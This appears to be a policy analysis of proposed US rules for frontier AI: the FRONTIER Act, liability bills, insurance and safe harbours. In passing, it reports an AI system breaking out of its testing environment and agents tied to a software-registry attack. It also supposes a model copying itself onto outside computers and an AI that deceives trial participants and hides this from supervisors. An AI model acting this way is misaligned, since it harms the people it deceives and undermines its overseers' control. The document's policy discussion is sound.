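The administration still rejects a licensing system, but MeriTalk reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports. Another Cato Institute article urges caution even there, because voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice once government buyers and courts rely on them.

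The case as a whole depends on these factual claims:

- Customers learn of dangerous failures and punish them, including failures that harm outsiders.
- Models change faster than an agency could revise its tests.
- Compliance is expensive for the developers that a law would actually cover.
- A review would use up a considerable part of the lead over Chinese developers.
- Courts and agencies make developers pay often enough to influence decisions before release.
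- A formal review would give officials more scope for abuse than their existing powers over contracts and exports.

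## The case for binding duties to test, report and be audited

Supporters of binding duties doubt that customers, voluntary agreements and lawsuits make developers careful enough. They want Congress to require the largest developers to test their models and report what they find, and most also want outsiders to check the work. Some of the companies that these duties would cover agree. OpenAI, which published a paper on the democratic governance of frontier AI in June 2026, called for mandatory national safety rules in September.

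The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. When they released a draft in June, Trahan said the threats from AI were "here and growing by the day" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### Why supporters think voluntary testing falls short

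One argument for binding duties is that, without them, developers will tend to stop testing sooner than potential victims would want. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer most, and few of them are the developer's customers. The developer will weigh lost sales and a damaged reputation when deciding how much to test, but it has much less reason to weigh the patients' losses.

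Competition also discourages testing, because a developer that spends two extra months on tests gives a two-month lead to a rival that skips them. Requiring both companies to test would remove much of that disadvantage.

Outsiders can't easily reward the more careful company, because they don't see everything its tests found. Developers publish test results and safeguards in a system card when they release a model, but without a legal duty they choose what goes into it. When the FRONTIER Act came out, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

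Developers pay damages only after the harm has occurred. That works fairly well for small, frequent harms, because a company that pays for the first few will fix its product. But even the first catastrophe may be intolerable, and the developer may not have enough money to pay the damages.

Each step in this argument is plausible, but its overall strength depends on how many worthwhile tests developers now skip, which outsiders can't count. The argument also doesn't establish which duty Congress should impose. Requiring developers to publish test results would help people who can't see them today, but a developer could still publish an alarming result and release the model.

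### Disclosure, audit or approval

The lightest version only requires developers to disclose their safety policies and test results and to report incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed prompt reporting of incidents such as losing control of an agent or the failure of a critical safeguard, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Several states already have disclosure laws. Disclosure costs little and lets developers choose their tests, but readers have to trust a developer's description of its own work.

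An audit gives someone other than the developer access to the records. It can be a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what its policy promised, or an adequacy audit, which also checks whether the policy was good enough. A weak policy could pass a compliance audit, as it could under the White House Accord. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a House seat in November, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them.

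Under the strictest version, developers have to wait for the government before releasing a model. Gottheimer and Lawler's November bill, the American AI Security Act, comes close to this. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access before the initial release and again before releasing a substantially modified model. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That default addresses much of the worry about endless delay, but it also means that an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by not finishing its review in time.

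Others want the government to have the power to stop models without routinely reviewing them. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further and would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

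Such a power could also protect companies. In a commentary on the June draft, LawAI, a legal research institute, objected to officials using legally questionable authorities that weren't designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible. The Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic in June 2026 fits LawAI's description fairly well.

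### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The sponsors' first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft dated 4 June 2026. They later split it into separate bills for the committees responsible for each subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones.

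| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
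| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it also kept its models in-house, it would never have to publish a model report, because that duty begins with deployment. It would still have to report serious incidents.

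The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the Act would cover fewer of those models over time, and only Congress could correct that.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by size and by cause. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

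- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and neither does harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

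### One model from training to release

A hypothetical developer has $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years, which puts it in the top tier. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations while every part of the Act is in force.

The company already has a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold. Under the Act, the framework must explain how the company assesses each model and decides whether to release it or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements, and the company must follow its framework. This amounts to a testing duty, although the company chooses most of the tests. The company also sends the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models.

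Suppose the testers find that the model gives novices unpublished information that helps them grow a pathogen. The result crosses a threshold in the framework, so the company has to follow its own procedure, perhaps by adding filters and repeating the test. No official has to approve the outcome. If the company ignored the procedure, the yearly auditor should notice, and the fine could reach $1 million per day of violation.

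By the day of release, the company must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but must send the Under Secretary the full version. The report may come out with the model, so outsiders would have no time to object before release. If the company first releases the model to partners who must keep it confidential for security reasons, the public report can wait until a wider release.

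A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) has continuous access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. It judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate and reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. But the Act does not require the IVO to examine a model before release. If the IVO reports in March and the model comes out in April, the next regular report might not arrive until September. If the IVO concludes between reports that its earlier verdict no longer holds, it must report this within seven days, and it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

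The pathogen problem would probably come to light, because laboratories know to look for it. Suppose the model also tends to copy itself onto outside computers during long tasks, and neither the company nor the IVO has thought to test for that. The model would go on sale with that flaw. Once the company had good reason to believe it had lost control of the model, it would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. Both deadlines depend on what the company has noticed, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report.

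Some failures would be too small for the Act to cover. A model that cheated 100,000 people out of $500 each, in separate conversations, would do $50 million of damage, but no single incident would come near $1 billion.

The company might also refuse to fix a problem the IVO found. It has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. Section 5 sets a fine for failing to reply or for misleading the government, but not for failing to make the recommended fix. Regulations might narrow this gap. Otherwise, the government's main remaining power is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

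The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order restricting or suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, during which the company can get a hearing inside the department but can go to court only on constitutional grounds. A final order needs written findings and is open to court review. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

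The Act would also make these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised use of other powers, though an official could still use them by claiming a different reason.

### When the developer pays its auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one when the contract ends, so auditors who want work will learn to be lenient, even though the company is unlikely to demand a false report.

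For the yearly compliance audit, the Act lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids making payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no such rule on fees. It requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which in practice means choosing and presumably paying it, and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. An applicant for an IVO licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry.

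Other provisions do more to protect an IVO's independence. The government receives each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and proposed an adequate fix.

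That last threat may be weaker than it looks. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could work for years before anything exposed it. Victims could rarely sue it, because the Act gives IVOs immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Competition between IVOs could make the problem worse as long as developers choose their own IVO. Much of the conflict of interest would disappear if the Under Secretary assigned an IVO to each developer and paid it from an industry levy, but the bill doesn't provide for this.

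The standard that IVOs apply also allows them to be lenient, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can nearly always describe large benefits, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit.

### Capture, stale tests and weak expertise

The sponsors answer the charge that rules protect large companies from small ones by saying that small ones are mostly exempt. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, that the bill covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". A developer just inside the large tier spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so even a compliance cost of $10 million a year would be about 3% of its AI spending. The sponsors' reply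 is convincing for start-ups, but less so for a challenger approaching the top tier, where the IVO's continuous access begins.

OpenAI's support for mandatory rules is ambiguous evidence in their favor. The company may want to make it harder for rivals to compete, or it may already do most of what such a law would require and want other companies to do the same. In the second case, the law would change little at OpenAI, and its benefit would come from changes at less careful companies.

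Fathom has thought most about tests that go out of date. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said. The Act therefore sets a goal of adequate protection against catastrophic risk and lets each IVO propose its own methods. The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements every year and revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete. This answers the complaint about fixed tests well, but two IVOs might test similar models in quite different ways, which would make their verdicts hard to compare.

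The sponsors also offer private verifiers as a way to make up for weak government expertise. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Gottheimer's objection that outside testers lack security clearances is strongest for nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, where the most relevant knowledge is often secret.

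Even with private verifiers, the government still needs its own experts. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must judge every element of its testing plan adequate, which takes much the same knowledge as testing a model. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the office's present budget. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for the Under Secretary apart from registration fees.

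### Preemption and Trahan's rewrite

Preemption has caused the most opposition among people who otherwise want regulation. The June draft would, for three years, have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. More than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove that clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

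The July bill narrowed the clause but dropped the three-year limit. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still pass laws on other subjects, including child safety and how businesses use AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supports the bill because of this change, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

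ARI, led by former congressman Brad Carson, still objects that preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's dates support this objection. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days allowed, very large developers might not need an IVO until at least 18 months after the bill became law.

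Preemption would also cover more companies than the federal duties do. It would protect anyone who builds an AI model, including companies below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which have no duties under the Act. Neither federal nor state law would then require those companies to disclose catastrophic risks.

Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections. Her rewrite would turn the clause into what she calls "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By the end of November she had released a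 summary but not the full text.

The figures for the June draft in this table come partly from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and the whistleblower entry comes from *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
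|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | State laws on model development, for three years | New state duties in three areas, with no end date | Only state laws weaker than the federal one |
| Main threshold | Annual revenue above $500 million | Three tiers by computation, revenue and spending | Not yet published |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Wider reporting |
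| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Not yet published |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None in this bill | Not yet published |

A federal floor would let states fill gaps in the federal law, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 48 hours but set much lower fines than the federal law, and a developer could argue in court that the state law was weaker overall.

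The bill's prospects are uncertain. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, and Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a vote in December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in a full House. Trahan therefore needs some Republican votes. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws. Under Trahan's rewrite, he would give up much of what he wanted. He had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them.

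## The case for liability in place of testing rules

Lawmakers who require tests must also choose who decides which tests are enough. Supporters of liability would leave that judgment to developers and make them pay for the harm their models cause. A developer that expects to pay has a financial reason to look for dangerous failures, and it can replace an outdated test without waiting for an agency to change a rule.

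Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

The idea gained support in Washington in the autumn of 2026. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wants more AI regulation than the White House does, predicted that companies facing liability would give "a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

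Some of liability's strongest supporters don't want to rely on it alone. Hawley has also sponsored a bill for a testing programme at the Department of Energy (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, with other measures to fill the gaps.

### When liability works better than rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

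A developer usually understands its model better than an official does, because it chose the training data and can run the model as often as it likes. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. The developer's advantage shrinks where the relevant knowledge is classified, as it is for nuclear weapons.

Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. A leading developer could probably compensate a hospital if its agent crashed the hospital's computers, but not the victims of an epidemic.

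Liability also does little to deter a developer, even one that can afford to pay damages, if nobody sues. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. If an attack left less obvious clues, its victims might never learn whom to sue. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than those of a particular tonne of carbon dioxide, which is true, but they could still be too hard to trace for a lawsuit.

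Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. But regulation of frontier AI would cover only a handful of companies, and a trial over why a model behaved as it did could take years of expert testimony.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. Frontier models create both kinds of risk, since an agent could delete a customer's records or help someone grow a pathogen. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that using both together is generally better than using either alone. His work therefore supports liability for a large share of AI accidents, but it doesn't support dropping testing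 rules for the largest ones.

### Precautions that a court can't see

A court deciding a negligence case has to identify something the defendant should have done. It can do this when the precaution is familiar and leaves evidence, but many precautions are unfamiliar and leave no evidence. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because an injured person would struggle to prove that it clearly needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any crane accident, so it will buy a safer crane if that costs less than the accidents it prevents. An earlier draft (Shavell, 2018) used the example of drivers who text, since a victim often can't prove that the driver was looking at a phone.

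Strict liability gives developers a reason to do much pre-release testing that negligence does not. Suppose a developer could run an unusual test that costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm, so running the test saves it $8 million. Under negligence, if no other company runs the test and no court would blame the developer for omitting it, the developer saves $2 million by skipping it. The same applies to how long and how hard testers work, which a court can hardly measure.

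Strict liability also affects how many risky models a company releases. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, even if it releases ten models a year instead of two.

Developers may also fear their own test records. If a negligence case depends on what a company knew, a test that finds a danger can become evidence against the company. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains much less by not finding out.

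Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that reasonable care means following established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so he wants developers to have a reason to invent better ones. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field.

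American courts could resist imposing strict liability on AI developers, because they generally reserve it for activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even when people take care. Blasting meets both conditions, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. But courts interpret "common" broadly. Shavell explains that even one company's electricity network can count as common if its wires run throughout a community. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could argue that its activity is common for the same reason. Shavell considers it a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon, and this requirement doesn't apply to claims over defective products. Congress could also impose strict liability by statute.

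The usual objection is that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only innovation whose risks exceed its expected benefits, and that governments can directly subsidise benefits to the public. His reply depends on courts measuring harm fairly accurately and on subsidies reaching the right projects. He admits that people can dispute how well existing subsidies do this.

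### Making survivable accidents stand in for catastrophes

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so courts couldn't collect damages afterward. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens.

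His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

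Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. In total, the developer would pay $2.01 billion for an accident that caused $10 million in damage.

The example leaves out the chance that the smaller accident never happens. If a developer thinks before release that such an accident has a 10% chance of happening, it expects to pay only $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the $2 billion catastrophic risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay the full $2 billion. If the chance were 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, which could bankrupt the company. Weil's method therefore works best for dangers that cause smaller accidents fairly often before a disaster. He accepts that it works badly when such accidents are unlikely.

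Existing law is also an obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In this example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil says state courts could change these rules themselves, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they decide what to build.

A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2% probability, relying on rival experts, and an estimate of 0.02% instead would cut the punitive award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, before release, when they know less. That is a fair reply, though a regulator can require a cheap and useful test without choosing an exact probability.

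A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the small accident is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers gain most from fixing the cause common to both.

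### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant could win by proving any of these:

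- The developer designed the system without reasonable care.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't do what the developer had expressly promised.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last claim imposes strict liability, so a developer could lose even after taking "all possible care". But the claimant would still have to show a defect, which makes the bill narrower than Weil's proposal. The bill defines design to include testing and any unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system. A person harmed by an untested capability could therefore argue that poor testing was a design failure.

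A claimant who alleges a defective design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This could be hard for an outsider who has never seen how the developer trained the model. The bill would make it somewhat easier by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong.

The bill would make contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability for these claims unenforceable. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could sue the deployer, the company that put the model to use, to the same extent as the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement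 in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, adds that the deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. Large customers would therefore have a reason to ask how well a developer tests its models and whether it could pay a claim.

The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill as soon as it appeared, arguing in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that it would set back American AI and the economy. The bill has made little visible progress since. PolicyRisk's legislative tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" on 30 August 2026, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

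Other proposals use parts of the same approach. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put similar liability terms into a March 2026 discussion draft that would also override some state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (October 2026).

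Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want criminal liability as well. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could avoid liability by never testing whether its agent could hack. The bill was still pending on 9 November.

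### A developer that can't pay for the harm

The main objection to relying on liability is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for the full harm it causes. It can pay damages only up to the value of its assets and insurance, so any harm beyond that amount has no further effect on its decisions.

The table shows how much of each harm three hypothetical developers could pay for, counting insurance and the assets a court could collect. The $1 billion figure is the FRONTIER Act's property-damage threshold for catastrophic risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. The $1 trillion figure is Weil's.

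| Harm | Developer with $2 billion | Developer with $50 billion | Developer with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All | All | All |
| $100 billion | 2% | 50% | All |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |

If the $1 trillion harm has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected loss to society is $1 billion, and a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth almost any price below that. The developer with $50 billion has an expected loss of only $50 million, so it would reject a safeguard that cost $60 million.

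The columns also overstate how much developers with high market values could pay. A court couldn't collect $500 billion from a company with that market value, because much of the value depends on future sales, which a catastrophe would probably destroy. Shareholders can lose what they invested but rarely have to pay more. The $100 billion figure also covers only direct damage. Trout and colleagues think such an event could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a wider economic slowdown.

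Liability still has some use. Losing $50 billion would ruin the middle developer, and its managers will work hard to avoid that. Many tests also look for the causes of both small and large accidents, so a developer that wants to stop its agents from stealing customer data may find a weakness that could have led to much greater harm. The objection is strongest for precautions that guard only against catastrophe, such as testing whether a model would help someone with pathogens.

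The threat of prison can deter executives whose company couldn't pay damages, which is part of the appeal of the Hawley and Murphy bill. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

### What compulsory insurance could add

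Weil's answer is to require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, couldn't release the model. The developer would start paying for the risk at release rather than after an accident, and the insurer, with its own money at stake, would have a reason to ask for tests. In practice, the insurer could block a release, and Weil acknowledges that the requirement is partly regulation in advance.

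Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for part of the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for an insurance company that specialises in AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

He finds that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, because market pressure is weakest there and people tend to misjudge rare disasters. Insurers can add much less for small risks and for accidents involving the company's own customers, since the company already has commercial reasons to prevent those.

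Insurers also have to use that opportunity. They can inspect a policyholder, charge more for worse safety, leave it to pay the first part of any loss, or refuse cover. They have enforced safety codes and paid for research in some industries, but in others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore warns against a broad requirement that developers could satisfy with shallow cover. He prefers a narrow one for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, since the risk would stay with the developer.

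Members of a mutual insurer would help pay for each other's disasters, which gives them a reason to insist on good testing. They might also agree on tests that suit them all. If the mutual had only a few members and no rival insurer, nobody else in the market could correct them.

The insurance market is far from ready for this. Trout and colleagues describe most coverage of AI agents as "silent", meaning that older policies may cover the losses without mentioning AI or charging for it. Insurers have begun to exclude these losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government action to build a stronger market. One problem is that more than 80% of deployments rely on three model providers, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

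Insurers can't rely on past claims to set premiums when models change every few months. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on performance tests and red-teaming. A developer could then get a lower premium with good results and would pay more if its tests were weak. But someone would first have to show that the tests predict real losses.

Even successful insurance would leave the largest losses only partly covered. Trout and colleagues think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. A $5 billion policy would cover 5% of a $100 billion catastrophe, and the insurer would have little reason to care about losses above its limit. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds and government backstops for the rest. A backstop would help victims, but developers have less reason to prevent the largest losses if taxpayers pay for them. For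 this reason, Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear operators' liability and required insurance up to the cap.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all lawsuits if it meets a set standard. An AI developer might gain this protection by running specified tests or passing an independent audit.

Supporters of safe harbours can argue that careful testing gives developers little legal protection if courts make mistakes, because a careful developer can lose a case and a careless one can win. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that this unpredictability discourages new companies and useful innovation, and that society may do better to set some safety standards in advance. A safe harbour gives developers definite legal protection for meeting those standards. It could also address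 the catastrophic risks that a judgment-proof developer would otherwise discount, as long as the standard includes tests for them.

A safe harbour may lead developers to stop testing once they have done enough to qualify. Suppose the standard calls for 40 tests. A developer that would otherwise run 25 has a reason to run 15 more, but one that would have run 60 can stop at 40 and keep its protection. The overall effect depends on how the standard compares with the testing developers would do anyway, and on how quickly it is updated. A complete safe harbour would also remove the main advantage of strict liability, since a developer would no longer pay for harm that a precaution outside the standard could have prevented.

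Lawmakers can give developers partial protection from liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could count compliance with safety rules in a developer's favour, but the developer could still lose. Breaking a rule would make its product defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed. A law could instead protect developers only from punitive damages, so that victims still receive compensation. It could also withdraw protection from a developer that knew about a danger the standard had missed, but that would give developers a reason not to look for dangers the standard doesn't cover.

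The administration's November advice on limiting liability would create a safe harbour for reporting incidents, but not for testing. Developers may report more incidents as a result. But a developer that expects leniency for promptly reporting a failure has less reason to test for it before releasing a model.

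## How legal pressure changes a developer's decision to test

After training a model, a developer has to decide how long to test it before release. Another week of testing delays sales but lowers the chance that a dangerous failure reaches the public. A testing duty sets a minimum testing time. Liability and reporting duties work less directly, by making the developer bear more of the harm it causes. A short calculation can show how much each might change the decision, but only with invented numbers.

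### How long a developer would choose to test

Let q be the chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. If the developer releases the model without finding the flaw, the flaw will cause H dollars of harm. The developer expects to bear a share s of that harm through damages, fines and lost business. Each week of delay costs it c dollars. The chance that testers find an existing flaw within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 22% after one week, 63% after four and 95% after twelve, so each week of testing adds less than the one before. Assume for now that the developer fixes every flaw it finds.

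A developer that tests for t weeks then has an expected cost of

ct + qsH·e^(−t/4)

The first term is the cost of delay. The second is the developer's share of the harm from a flaw that its testers missed. More testing pays as long as it reduces the second term faster than it adds to the first, so the total is lowest at

t = 4·ln(qsH/4c)

When this gives zero or less, even the first week costs more than it saves, and the developer releases the model untested.

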